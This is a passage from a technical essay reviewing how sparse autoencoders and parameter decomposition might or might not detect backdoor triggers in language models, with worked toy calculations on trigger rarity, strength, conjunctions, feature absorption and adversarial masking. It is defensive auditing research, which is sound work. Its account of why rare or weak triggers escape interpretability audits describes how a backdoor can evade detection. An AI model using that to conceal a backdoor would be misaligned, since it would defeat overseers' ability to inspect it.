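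Another experiment tested the assumption of equal dimensionality. It used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions and had about the same total variance. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K was larger than the cluster's dimension. A TopK SAE with K = 32 would therefore represent the three simplest clusters well and the other two badly. The other SAEs used more latents on the more complex clusters and stayed above 80% for nearly all of them. At one setting, SpaDE's average number of active latents almost equalled each cluster's dimension.

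### Tests on trained networks

Hindupur and colleagues next trained a small two-layer language model on sentences from an artificial grammar resembling simple English, then trained SAEs on its activations, with parts of speech as the concepts. SpaDE's best latents reached an F1 of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower and did best at a different sparsity for each part of speech, and TopK needed a different K to reconstruct each one well. If anything, the comparison was unfair to SpaDE, because the results reported for the other three SAEs were the best from a search over settings, while SpaDE kept the settings that had worked on the clusters.

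They also used activations from the image model DINOv2 on photographs from ten classes. Each SAE had 200 latents. SpaDE had the most class-specific latents overall and reached an F1 score of 1 for four classes: tench (a fish), English springer, French horn and gas pump. This is weaker evidence than the cluster tests, because the image classes are human labels and DINOv2 may not represent each class as a single feature.

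A high F1 also doesn't show that the model uses what the latent detects. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024), the source of the grammar, trained small models on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and the simple English. It found one latent that was active only on adjectives and another that was active when an arithmetic expression needed exactly one more part to be complete. Fixing these latents at values from strongly negative to strongly positive while the model wrote text hardly changed the mix of parts of speech, and in the arithmetic examples the model completed every expression with the correct number of parts at every value tested. A latent that responds perfectly to a trigger could likewise play no part in producing the backdoored behaviour.

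SpaDE has not performed best in every later comparison. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) studied a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello, and tried to detect illegal moves from how far its activations jumped from one move to the next. Applied directly to the activations, the detector ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time. A gated SAE, which computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, did best among eight SAE designs that included SpaDE and a variant of it. Using its latents raised the figure to about 75%. Because the measure combines all the latents, it is only weak evidence of whether any single latent isolates a concept.

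### What several latents can isolate together

The cluster tests evaluate each latent separately. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead ask what a group of ReLU latents can isolate if the group counts as detecting a concept only when all its members are active. Their answer uses the convex hull of a set of points, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

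They prove that a single ReLU latent can isolate a concept exactly when the concept's convex hull does not touch the convex hull of all the other activations. A group of latents that are active together can isolate it exactly when the concept's hull contains none of the other activations. Both theorems add a condition about limit points. The disc inside the ring fails the test for one latent but passes the test for a group, since three half-planes can enclose it in a triangle. The ring fails both tests because its hull contains the disc. Several latents could still cover separate arcs of the ring, but no such group could isolate the whole ring.

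These theorems establish which boundaries are possible, but not which ones training finds. In a test on two-dimensional clusters, one ReLU latent reached an F1 of 0.405 on a concept surrounded by other clusters, and seven reached 0.887. For a TopK SAE, the score rose from 0.441 with one latent to 0.958 with three. On photographs of tench, five ReLU latents raised the score from 0.446 to 0.768.

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 concepts from images and restaurant-style reviews. With ReLU, 13 of the concepts scored best when more than one latent was used. Across both designs, the best score for 12 of the 15 concepts came from using just one TopK latent. Competition between latents gives each TopK latent several boundaries, so one can capture a concept that would otherwise take a group of latents.

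Conjunctions also appeared in SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Zhang and colleagues looked for a latent that matched tokens beginning with both a space and a capital letter. No single latent did, and the closest match was the overlap of two latents.

### Opposite directions, curves and surfaces

ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK all prevent latents from being negative, so a single latent can't represent both values of a feature when they lie in opposite directions. If x = αd, with α = 1 for "man" and α = −1 for "woman", a latent with direction d can represent only "man". The SAE misses "woman" unless it has a second latent with direction −d. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) removes the restriction by keeping the K scores with the largest absolute values. One of its latents was positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

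Across four language models, AbsTopK usually reconstructed activations better than TopK or JumpReLU. The researchers also used the latents to make models safer. In one layer of Qwen3-4B, this raised the score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK, 79.1 with JumpReLU and 78.2 with TopK. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK, 75.0 with JumpReLU and 75.2 with TopK. AbsTopK's gains over the other two are modest. Their nonnegative design may be convenient for an audit, because each side of a feature gets its own latent and its own label. Someone who read only the most positive examples of an AbsTopK latent would miss what its negative side detects.

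Other features vary continuously, and their activations lie along a curve or surface called a manifold. For example, days of the week form a loop. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. An SAE captures a manifold when a small, fixed group of latents represents every point on it. It shatters the manifold when different latents cover different stretches, with little overlap. Dilution is the intermediate case, in which many partly redundant latents are active and no small group is sufficient.

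To find out when each outcome occurs, they built 48 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and made each data point a sum of points from a few of them. The TopK SAEs captured the manifolds best when they used about four latents per input. With fewer, they shattered the manifolds, and with many more, they diluted them. The researchers then trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, keeping only those that explained more than 85% of the variance in its activations. These SAEs diluted the model's manifolds, needing far more latents than each manifold had dimensions. For the days of the week, the regions where particular latents dominated had the shapes that Hindupur and colleagues' analysis predicts, with angular divisions for TopK and flat ones for the basic ReLU SAE.

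Calendar years were another of the manifolds. Most of the SAEs had some latents for a year's last digit and others for its decade. Such an SAE may have no latent for 2024 itself, and would instead represent it with "ends in 4" and "2020s". The year in Kumar's trigger could therefore appear as two ordinary latents with harmless labels, unless the fine-tuning gave the triggered prompts their own direction.

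Bhalla and colleagues can partly reassemble such fragments by fitting a statistical model of which latents tend to activate together and which exclude one another. Without labels, this method recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a previously unknown group for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They consider the method an unreliable workaround because many latents take part in several concepts. It also depends on the data, so it could not learn a trigger's pattern from text that lacks the trigger.

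### Influences other than shape

Several choices besides the encoder's shape affect what an SAE finds. Menon and colleagues replaced their models' activations with SAE reconstructions and counted how often the models still produced valid strings. For the English grammar, TopK SAEs averaged 92% valid strings without normalisation (rescaling of the vectors) and 0.4% when both inputs and reconstructions were normalised. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty averaged about 1% or less under every normalisation scheme. These averages include poorly chosen settings, so they show how sensitive the method is to its settings, not how well a carefully tuned SAE would do.

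Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, kept the architecture fixed and changed only the scale of the inputs. They generated data from 16 known directions in eight dimensions, with two directions active at a time, and trained the same TopK SAE design on stretched and unstretched versions of the data. Stretching made some dimensions up to 100 times as large relative to others but preserved the information in the data. On the unstretched data, the average cosine similarity between the SAE's directions and the true ones was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. On the stretched data, it was 0.50. If one dimension is 100 times larger than another, the same relative error adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error, so the SAE neglects the smaller dimensions. It could therefore miss a trigger in one of those dimensions even if a half-space would isolate that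 trigger perfectly.

Constraints on the encoder's weights also affect what it finds. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) shows that when the encoder and decoder share the same unit-length directions and have no offsets, training pushes latents that are active together towards perpendicular directions. Adding offsets or separate encoder directions lets those latents overlap.

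### From concept geometry to triggers

None of these studies examined a backdoored model, so we can only infer how their results apply to triggers. That depends on how the model represents the trigger at the layer the SAE reads.

The easiest case is the one described earlier, where a half-space isolates a trigger because it has a strong direction that nothing else uses. SpaDE would be a worse choice here. Suppose the trigger moves an activation by 1 unit, while a change of subject moves it by 10. Two triggered prompts on different subjects are about 10 units apart, but the triggered and untriggered versions of one prompt are only 1 unit apart, so a SpaDE latent would tend to group prompts by subject. The tests that favoured SpaDE didn't include this situation because they used mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a language model's activation usually combines many features.

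A trigger can be harder to isolate when the model stores it as a conjunction. Let a and b be the strengths of features for "Current Year" and "2024", with no separate feature for the two together. If each strength is always 0 or 1, the half-plane a + b > 1.5 isolates the prompts that contain both. If the strengths can range from 0 to 3, a prompt with a = 3 and b = 0 also passes this threshold. No other half-plane would work either, because (1, 1) lies inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3), and untriggered prompts can occupy all three corners. The SAE would still reconstruct the triggered activation accurately from its latents for the two parts.

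A trigger could also occupy a small region surrounded by ordinary activations, like the disc inside the ring. The two-dimensional examples probably exaggerate how often this happens. Given n + 1 points in general position in n dimensions (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), a flat boundary can separate any subset of them from the rest. So surrounding a small cluster on every side is much harder in several thousand dimensions than in two. Even if a suitable boundary exists, training may not find it, as the low scores on the near clusters suggest.

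Groups of latents would help someone who already knows the trigger. That person can label prompts as triggered or untriggered, rank the latents by F1 and combine the best ones, which is how Zhang and colleagues built their groups. They found that a concept left out of the SAE's training data was still partly detectable this way. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't label the prompts, and so would have to search combinations without a ranking to narrow them down. A dictionary of 16,384 latents contains about 134 million pairs and 733 billion groups of three.

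## What the training loss rewards, and when rare features are left out

An encoder needs a latent to isolate a trigger, even if its shape could isolate that trigger perfectly. Gradient descent moves latents towards whatever lowers the average loss, so a feature's chance of getting a latent depends on how much that latent would reduce the loss. For a single isolated feature, this reduction has a simple formula.

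### The gain from a latent of its own

Suppose a feature occurs on a fraction p of tokens, and each time adds a vector of length a to the activation, in a direction that nothing else uses. If no latent represents the feature, each occurrence adds a² to the squared error. As in the earlier calculation, a latent with the right direction does best by responding with strength a − λ/2, where λ is the price of latent activity. Each occurrence then costs λ²/4 in squared error and λ(a − λ/2) in penalty. Subtracting both from a² leaves (a − λ/2)², and averaging over all tokens gives

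gain = p(a − λ/2)²

The formula holds when a is greater than λ/2, and a weaker feature gains nothing.

With λ = 0.2, representing a common feature with p = 0.01 and a = 1 lowers the training loss by 0.0081. Representing a trigger that occurs on one token in a million lowers it by only about 0.000024, even with a = 5. To match the common feature, the trigger would need a strength of about 90, or would need to occur on about one token in 3,000 with a = 5.

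When latents are scarce, common features therefore get them before the trigger does. The trigger can still come ahead of features that are nearly as rare. A feature of strength 1 yields a smaller gain than this trigger if it occurs on fewer than about one token in 34,000. Whether the trigger gets a latent depends on how many features yield larger gains and whether the dictionary has room for all of them.

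The gain is also proportional to p in other SAE designs. A TopK SAE has no penalty, so the gain is pa². Some JumpReLU SAEs add a fixed penalty λ for each active latent, whatever its strength, so the gain is p(a² − λ). In practice the gain may be smaller, because existing latents often reconstruct part of the trigger already. If latents for "Current Year" and "2024" account for most of a triggered activation, only the remainder counts towards a.

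### When latents are plentiful

Rarity matters much less if the dictionary can grow without limit. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) analyses ideal dictionaries, in which each latent takes the best value for every activation instead of one computed by an encoder. In the notation used here, a new latent can lower the loss if at least one training activation has a residual longer than λ/2. This condition depends on the worst-reconstructed activation, not the average, so p does not affect it. A trigger with a = 5 would exceed the limit of λ/2 = 0.1 the first time it occurred.

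If the dictionary has no spare latent, the trigger can stay in the residual. Dorrell shows that a dictionary can be stable while it omits a feature, provided the feature varies widely enough while each existing latent is off. Small adjustments to those latents then do not lower the loss.

Real dictionaries have a limited number of latents, and common features can use up many of them. In Dorrell's limiting case of a very wide dictionary, one optimal solution has a separate latent for every data point. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives a smaller example, with data on a circle and SAEs of 4, 8 and 24 latents. The SAEs could slightly reduce their loss by dividing the circle among more latents, each covering a shorter arc. They may do this instead of representing rarer features. In the earlier trigger example, a second latent that increased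 the common feature's gain by 1% would reduce the loss by 0.000081, over three times the reduction from the trigger's latent.

### A trigger that never occurs in the training data

In the formula, p is how often the trigger occurs in the SAE's own training text. If the trigger never occurs there, representing it does not reduce the training loss, regardless of its strength or the SAE's design.

A very rare trigger can easily be absent from an SAE's training text by chance. If a trigger occurs independently on one token in a billion, a training set of 50 million tokens has about a 95% chance of not containing it. An experimenter who reports that an SAE has no latent for a trigger should also report how often the trigger occurred in the SAE's training text.

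Omissions of this kind also affect ordinary behaviour. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites a case in which SAEs trained on general pretraining text had no features for refusing a request, while SAEs trained on chat data, where refusals occur, did. Someone who has a backdoor's trigger can likewise add triggered prompts to the training text, but an auditor without the trigger doesn't know what to add.

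### Why extreme sparsity can help recovery

In the analysis by Cui and colleagues, features shrink or vanish, but SAEs can recover the true features if these are extremely sparse, meaning that each is almost always inactive. This exception seems to contradict the gain formula.

In their model, every feature is active independently and with the same probability. The features' directions overlap, forming opposite pairs or regular polygons. The SAE has at least as many latents as features, uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder, and has no offsets or sparsity penalty. They prove that the reconstruction error is smallest when each latent has the direction of one true feature, with any extra latents unused. The latents' activity can still be wrong even when the dictionary is correct.

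One of their examples has three features in two dimensions. The first has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second dimension. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), because the last two mostly cancel. The encoder returns (0.5, 0.2, 0), which reconstructs the activation perfectly but reduces the second feature from 1.0 to 0.2 and the third from 0.8 to 0. Anyone reading the latents would conclude that the first feature was the strongest, when it was actually the weakest.

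As in the earlier example of two opposite features sharing a dimension, this error occurs only when both features are active. As the probability that each feature is active approaches zero, almost every activation that contains any feature contains just one, and the SAE recovers it exactly. In a synthetic test with 200 latents and a 20-dimensional input, Cui and colleagues found that each latent responded to fewer true features on average as the features became sparser.

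Their result is compatible with the gain formula because it concerns features that are all equally rare. Lowering p for every feature reduces every gain by the same factor, so the features keep the same ranking. The ranking doesn't matter in their case because there are enough latents for every feature. In the earlier example, the trigger was far rarer than the features it competed with, and there weren't enough latents for all of them. The proof identifies the best solution but doesn't show that training finds it.

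A trigger's own rarity doesn't protect it from interference either. If its direction is opposite to that of an unrelated feature that is active on 10% of tokens, that feature will interfere with about 10% of the trigger's occurrences, whether the trigger occurs once in a thousand tokens or once in a billion.

Cui and colleagues propose giving more weight to the parts of the reconstruction that mix fewer features. In their synthetic test, they used each input dimension's variance as a proxy for how few features it mixes. A rare trigger adds little variance, so this weighting could make it even easier to miss. On the language model Pythia-160M, a weighted loss raised the average interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points, but that score doesn't measure how many features the SAE fails to learn.

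### Matching activation rates to occurrence rates

The gain formula compares a finished latent with no latent, and doesn't account for how training produces the latent. Chen, Sheen and colleagues studied this process in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2026), using synthetic data in which all features had the same occurrence rate. They controlled each latent's activation rate (the fraction of inputs on which it is active) and measured how many features the SAE recovered. Latents reliably learned features when their activation rate was close to the features' occurrence rate, an effect they call neuron resonance.

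The match doesn't have to be exact. If q is the latent's activation rate and d is the number of dimensions, their theory gives a range of roughly

p ≤ q ≤ min(√p, dp)

ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 2,000, a latent could learn a feature that occurs on one token in a million while being active on up to about one in a thousand. For a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens, the upper limit is about one in 500,000. These figures are only rough guides for a trigger, because the simplified theorem assumes random feature directions and the same occurrence rate for every feature.

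Chen and colleagues use this result in a training method called Group Bias Adaptation (GBA). It divides the latents into groups, ten by default, with target activation rates from 10% down to 0.01%. Gradient descent adjusts the latents' directions, and a separate rule adjusts their offsets. This rule makes a latent more selective when it is active more often than its target, and more sensitive when it is almost never active.

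GBA still trains on average reconstruction error, so representing the trigger still reduces the loss only slightly. But GBA changes which features compete for which latents. A latent with a target of one token in 10,000 can't represent the whole of a feature that occurs on one token in 100. Common features could still occupy such latents by splitting into narrow pieces. The lowest default target is about 50 times too high for the one-in-a-billion feature above.

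In one synthetic test, half of the 384 features were rarer than the other half. GBA recovered substantially more features than a version with a single target rate when the rarer half occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the common half. The average feature occurred on one input in 128, far more often than a one-in-a-million trigger would.

On Gemma 2 2B, GBA kept 97% of its latents alive, compared with 87% for TopK, and scored best among seven SAE designs on four of nine measures. But neither GBA nor TopK produced a stable dictionary. When Chen and colleagues repeated training on Qwen2.5-1.5B from different random starting points, only 0.37% of GBA's latents and 0.32% of TopK's had a close match in another run. A trigger latent missing from one dictionary might therefore appear in another trained on the same data.

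### Occurrence rate and coverage in language models

The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 gave early evidence that occurrence rate matters in real models. The rarer a concept was in the training text, the larger the dictionary had to be to contain a latent for it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) reports that the dictionaries had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but not for smaller places such as coffee shops and street intersections. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens might need a dictionary of a billion latents.

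This suggests that a dictionary needs about 1/p live latents to reliably represent a concept that appears in a fraction p of tokens. A dictionary of 16,384 latents would cover concepts down to about one token in 16,000. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had only 12 million live latents. That SAE would cover concepts down to about one token in 12 million, so it could have covered a one-in-a-million trigger if the trigger behaved like an ordinary concept.

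O'Neill and colleagues recount that Claude 3 Sonnet could also list every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. The model's ability to list the boroughs doesn't prove that it had a separate feature for each one, because it could represent a borough as a combination of more general features. How often a concept occurs is also only correlated with whether the SAE has a feature for it, and rare concepts may differ from common ones in other ways, such as how strongly the model represents them.

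### Narrower training data and tilted risk

Training on narrower text increases p for the features that occur in it. Suppose a trigger occurs only in a subject area that makes up 0.1% of ordinary text. Training only on text from that area would raise the trigger's rate from one token in a million to one in a thousand. With a = 5 and λ = 0.2, its gain would rise from 0.000024 to 0.024, three times that of the common feature in the earlier example.

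O'Neill and colleagues tested the general idea by training SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance in the activations of Gemma 2 models than general SAEs did. Their reconstruction error was also harder to predict from the activations with a linear map, which suggests that it contained fewer linear features that the SAEs had missed. Some latents responded to specific subjects such as infectious mononucleosis. The designers had chosen the right subject for their SAEs, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger may not be able to do.

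Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned a general SAE on text that resembled a small set of examples. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of examples to retrieve 13.9 million tokens from a general corpus. The resulting SAE represented more of the rare words in physics papers than one fine-tuned on the whole corpus. They counted a word as represented if it was among the ten words that some latent most strongly promoted in the model's output, which is only an indirect measure of whether the SAE had learned the concept.

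They also tested a loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed tokens. If ℓᵢ is the ordinary SAE loss on token i in a batch of N tokens, the tilted risk is

R(t) = (1/t) log[(1/N) Σ exp(tℓᵢ)]

As t approaches zero, R(t) approaches the average loss, and as t grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose 999 tokens have a loss of 0.1 and one triggered token has a loss of 5. Under the average loss, the triggered token has 0.1% of the weight in the next training step. Under the tilted risk, it has about 12% with t = 1 and almost all of it with t = 10. A large tilt therefore nearly removes the disadvantage of being rare, but only in batches that contain the trigger. It also gives more weight to any other token that the SAE reconstructs badly.

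In a test on a very small language model, a general SAE with 64 latents and a tilt of a billion reconstructed rare tokens better than one trained on the average loss. It had smaller maximum errors but a slightly higher average error. In the physics experiment, raising the tilt also made rare words a larger share of those the SAE represented.

The best-known result in Muhamed and colleagues, a 12.5-percentage-point improvement, came from a specialised SAE without tilt. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M to distinguish professors from nurses in short biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. They then used SAE latents to find and remove the gender information. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession was 76.0% with the general SAEs and 88.5% with the specialised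 ones. When they retrained the classifier after removing the latents, the difference shrank to half a point, 89.0% against 89.5%.

The researchers in this experiment were like someone who already has the trigger, because they knew that gender was the problem and used labelled examples to choose which latents to remove. Gender is also not a rare concept. A variant with only an eighth of the latents is more relevant to scarcity. In that variant, the general SAEs reached 48.6% on the worst group, and fine-tuning them on the narrower text raised this to 78.8%.

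### Feature absorption

A rare feature can also distort the latent for a more general feature. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) explains how this happened to the earlier latent that responded to words beginning with S but not to "short".

Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. The activation for "short" is f₁ + f₂, and the activation for any other S word contains f₁ but not f₂. If each feature has its own latent, both latents are active on "short", so their total activity is 2.

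The SAE can reduce this total by changing both latents. The decoder direction of the "short" latent becomes f₁ + f₂, so this latent alone reconstructs the word. The encoder direction of the "starts with S" latent becomes f₁ − f₂. That latent then scores 1 − 1 = 0 on "short" and stays off, but it still responds to other S words. The reconstruction remains perfect, and the total activity on "short" falls from 2 to 1.

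If δ is the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, the average activity of the two latents is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the rate at which both features occur and p₁₀ the rate at which only the general one does. If 5% of tokens begin with S and 0.1% are "short", full absorption lowers the average from 0.051 to 0.050. Many SAEs require every decoder direction to have length 1. The "short" latent then needs an activity of about 1.41, which is still less than 2, so the penalty favours absorption there too.

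Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in an SAE with four latents and four known features. The SAE recovered all four features perfectly when they occurred independently. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific feature's latent. A weaker form of absorption appeared even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones.

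Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Enlarging a dictionary to cover rarer features may therefore make its general latents less reliable. GBA had the lowest absorption score of the designs Chen and colleagues compared, at 0.004 against 0.027 for TopK.

Dorrell shows that absorption is a property of optimal dictionaries, not a failure of training. In an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another latent is active. In an SAE for GPT-2 small, all of about 3,700 latents met a pairwise version of this condition on the SAE's training data, but the SAE did not meet it on French, German and computer code.

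Absorption could mislead an auditor who monitors a general latent, which in Kumar's model might be one that responds to any code with a security hole. If a more specific latent represents the security hole in prompts dated 2024, it could absorb the general feature and leave the general latent off whenever the backdoor is active. The general latent would then appear to detect insecure code but miss the cases the auditor cares about.

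If the trigger has no latent of its own, the latent for the general feature may take on a little of the trigger's direction. Suppose the general latent is active with strength 1 on one token in a thousand, and the trigger occurs on one in a thousand of those tokens with a = 5. The best direction for the latent would contain a trigger component of only about 0.005, which an auditor would be unlikely to notice.

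### Features that are small as well as rare

The gain from capturing a feature depends on how strongly the network represents it as well as how often it occurs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) finds that networks often represent complex features more weakly than simple ones, even when they compute both perfectly.

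In the first experiment, a network received 32 binary inputs and had to report two features. The easy one was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature explained far more of the variance in its last hidden layer than the hard one did. Each feature was present half the time, so rarity can't explain the difference.

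Learning order explained part of the gap between the easy and hard features. Teaching the network the hard feature first narrowed it, but the easy feature still dominated. The researchers then tried a wider range of hard features and counted every pattern of the relevant inputs, since a network can represent a complex feature through its parts. By this measure, the gap disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first.

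Another test compared features present in 50% of examples with equally difficult ones present in 10%. The rarer features explained less variance, but the network may have represented them just as strongly. A feature of fixed strength has less variance when it occurs less often, here 0.09 instead of 0.25 times the squared strength. The difficulty and learning-order results are therefore better evidence that a feature's strength can vary even when the network computes it equally well.

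The pattern has exceptions. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Simple networks trained with both Adam and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, sometimes slightly favoured the hard feature. In one layer of a language-like model, features that involved more tokens accounted for more of the variance, which might make a long trigger easier to find than a short one.

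A backdoor added by fine-tuning comes late in training and may depend on a complex condition, so these results suggest that its representation could be weak, though Lampinen and colleagues did not test backdoors or SAEs. If the one-in-a-million trigger had a strength of 1 instead of 5, its gain would fall from 0.000024 to 0.0000008. With a strength below 0.1, it would gain nothing even in an unlimited dictionary.

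Weak features can still have large effects on behaviour. When the researchers shifted the network's activations along each feature's direction, reversing the network's answer took a smaller shift for the hard feature than for the easy one. They also tried keeping only the main directions of variation in the activations. With two directions, the network's answers about the easy feature were still all correct, but its answers about the hard one were no better than chance until the researchers kept at least four.

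## Tools that decompose weights or read neurons directly

An SAE's loss depends on how far a feature moves the activation, not on what the model's later layers do with it. Two other kinds of tool start from the model's own parts. Parameter decomposition splits the weights, and neuron reading uses the network's existing neurons. Both avoid some of the causes of missed features described so far, but still rely on the inputs that researchers run through the model.

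### Structure in the data and structure in the model

Suppose two models have identical layers up to layer 10 and different layers after it. An SAE trained at layer 10 receives the same activations from both models, so it learns the same dictionary, even if their later layers use different features. The dictionary describes how the activations are distributed, which depends partly on the training text. It may or may not describe the parts the model uses to compute.

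*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by researchers at Goodfire and the MATS programme, gives an extreme example of the difference. For each training input, one could invent a component that reproduces the model's output on that input and declare it the only component needed there. The result would match every training output using one component at a time, but it would be a lookup table that anyone could build without looking inside the network. Dorrell's dictionary with one latent per data point is the SAE equivalent, and ordinary feature splitting is a milder form.

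Some activation-based tools take the model's computation into account. A transcoder, for example, uses sparse latents to predict the output of an MLP block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) from the block's input. But it replaces the block with a wider network of a different form, which may compute the same output in a different way. Parameter decomposition instead describes the computation using only pieces of the original weights.

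### Splitting a weight matrix

The simplest piece of a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, which reads along one direction v and writes along one direction u. Given an activation a, it outputs (v·a)u. Parameter decomposition approximates each weight matrix W as a sum of such pieces, called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

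For example, the matrix W with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) can be split by rows or by columns. On the input (3, 0), the row split needs both subcomponents to produce the output (3, 3). In the column split, one subcomponent reads the first coordinate and writes along (1, 1), and the other reads the second coordinate and writes along (1, −1). The second outputs zero on (3, 0), so removing it doesn't change the output. Both splits add up to W, but the column split needs only one subcomponent for this input.

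Training looks for splits of the second kind. Each subcomponent has a causal importance g for each token, a number from 0 to 1. The method multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g = 1, the mask must be 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g = 0, the mask can take any value, so the model must give nearly the same output whether the subcomponent is present, absent or partly present. One term in the loss penalises changes in the output, and another penalises high values of g.

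### From toy models to a language model

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), introduced in 2025, used gradients to estimate which components mattered for each input and kept a fixed number of them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three problems with APD: gradient estimates are often poor, it worked only for a narrow range of settings, and each component was as large as the whole network. With 10,000 components, a model of 28 million parameters would need 280 billion numbers.

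Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), by Bushnaq and colleagues, introduced the rank-one subcomponents and the masks, with r drawn at random. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of the full matrix's 2.4 million or so. The team tested SPD on small networks with known mechanisms, including the toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues and networks that spread a computation over several layers. SPD recovered the mechanisms in all of them, including two networks that APD could hardly decompose.

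Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), published in May 2026, extended the approach to a complete but small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 28 million of these lie outside the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that VPD split the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use after training. On average, the model needed 205 of them for each token.

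How well these subcomponents reproduce the model depends on how much one removes. The original model's prediction loss on held-out text was 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with every subcomponent present, 2.84 with random masks, and 2.99 with each subcomponent scaled by its causal importance. The original model had reached a loss of 2.99 after about 9% of its training, so the sparse explanation leaves out much of what the model learned later.

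VPD predicted text better than transcoders for a given number of active parts when each method used its usual loss, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers matched the training objectives. The results on splitting are clearer. In VPD runs with between half and four times the original number of subcomponents, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000 (by a slightly different count), while transcoders used nearly all of their latents at every size tested.

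In an SAE, common features can split across several latents and crowd out rare features. VPD left tens of thousands of subcomponents unused, so if it misses a backdoor, the reason is probably not a shortage of subcomponents.

### What adversarial ablation adds

SPD chooses its masks at random, so it can miss combinations of subcomponents that matter. Suppose 10,000 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each shift the same output by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards. With random masks the shifts mostly cancel, and the output typically changes by about 0.3, but an adversary who removes only the 5,000 that push upwards changes it by 50.

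VPD adds such an adversary, which adjusts the masks by gradient ascent during training to change the model's output as much as possible. The decomposition must become robust to those masks. This rules out the lookup table described earlier, since the adversary could switch on components invented for other inputs and ruin the output.

One prompt in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* shows how much adversarial masking can change the number of subcomponents a search finds. After "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. The first search found six subcomponents that raised this to 0.895 on their own. Randomly masking the rest gave 0.969, but adversarially masking them gave less than 0.0005. A second search that included the adversary needed 150 subcomponents, and the probability under attack was 0.443. The original six were enough to produce the right word but didn't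 account for everything the model did to produce it. Someone tracing a known backdoor could likewise miss part of the mechanism by stopping at the first small set that reproduces the behaviour.

The full decomposition withstands only a weak adversary. The researchers measured the change in the model's output with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of attack, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. For comparison, removing all the weight matrices gave 67. Complete robustness may not be desirable, because a strong enough adversary can add up tiny effects that play no real part in the computation, as in the example of 10,000 subcomponents.

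The adversary can miss backdoors because it searches only over masks, using inputs from the ordinary dataset. Suppose a backdoor's subcomponent reads along a direction v, and no ordinary activation a has a component along v. Then v·a = 0, and the subcomponent outputs zero under every mask. The adversary can weaken the subcomponent but can't supply the trigger. It might expose a backdoor in which some mechanism suppresses the harmful behaviour on ordinary inputs, because removing that mechanism would release the behaviour without the trigger.

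### Where a backdoor's weights can go

VPD's subcomponents don't have to add up to W by themselves. The method assigns whatever is left over to a remainder,

Δ = W − (u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …)

so the total is exact by definition. It would be exact even if the subcomponents explained nothing, because Δ would then be W itself. The weights of a backdoor therefore can't vanish from the account, but this alone doesn't make them visible.

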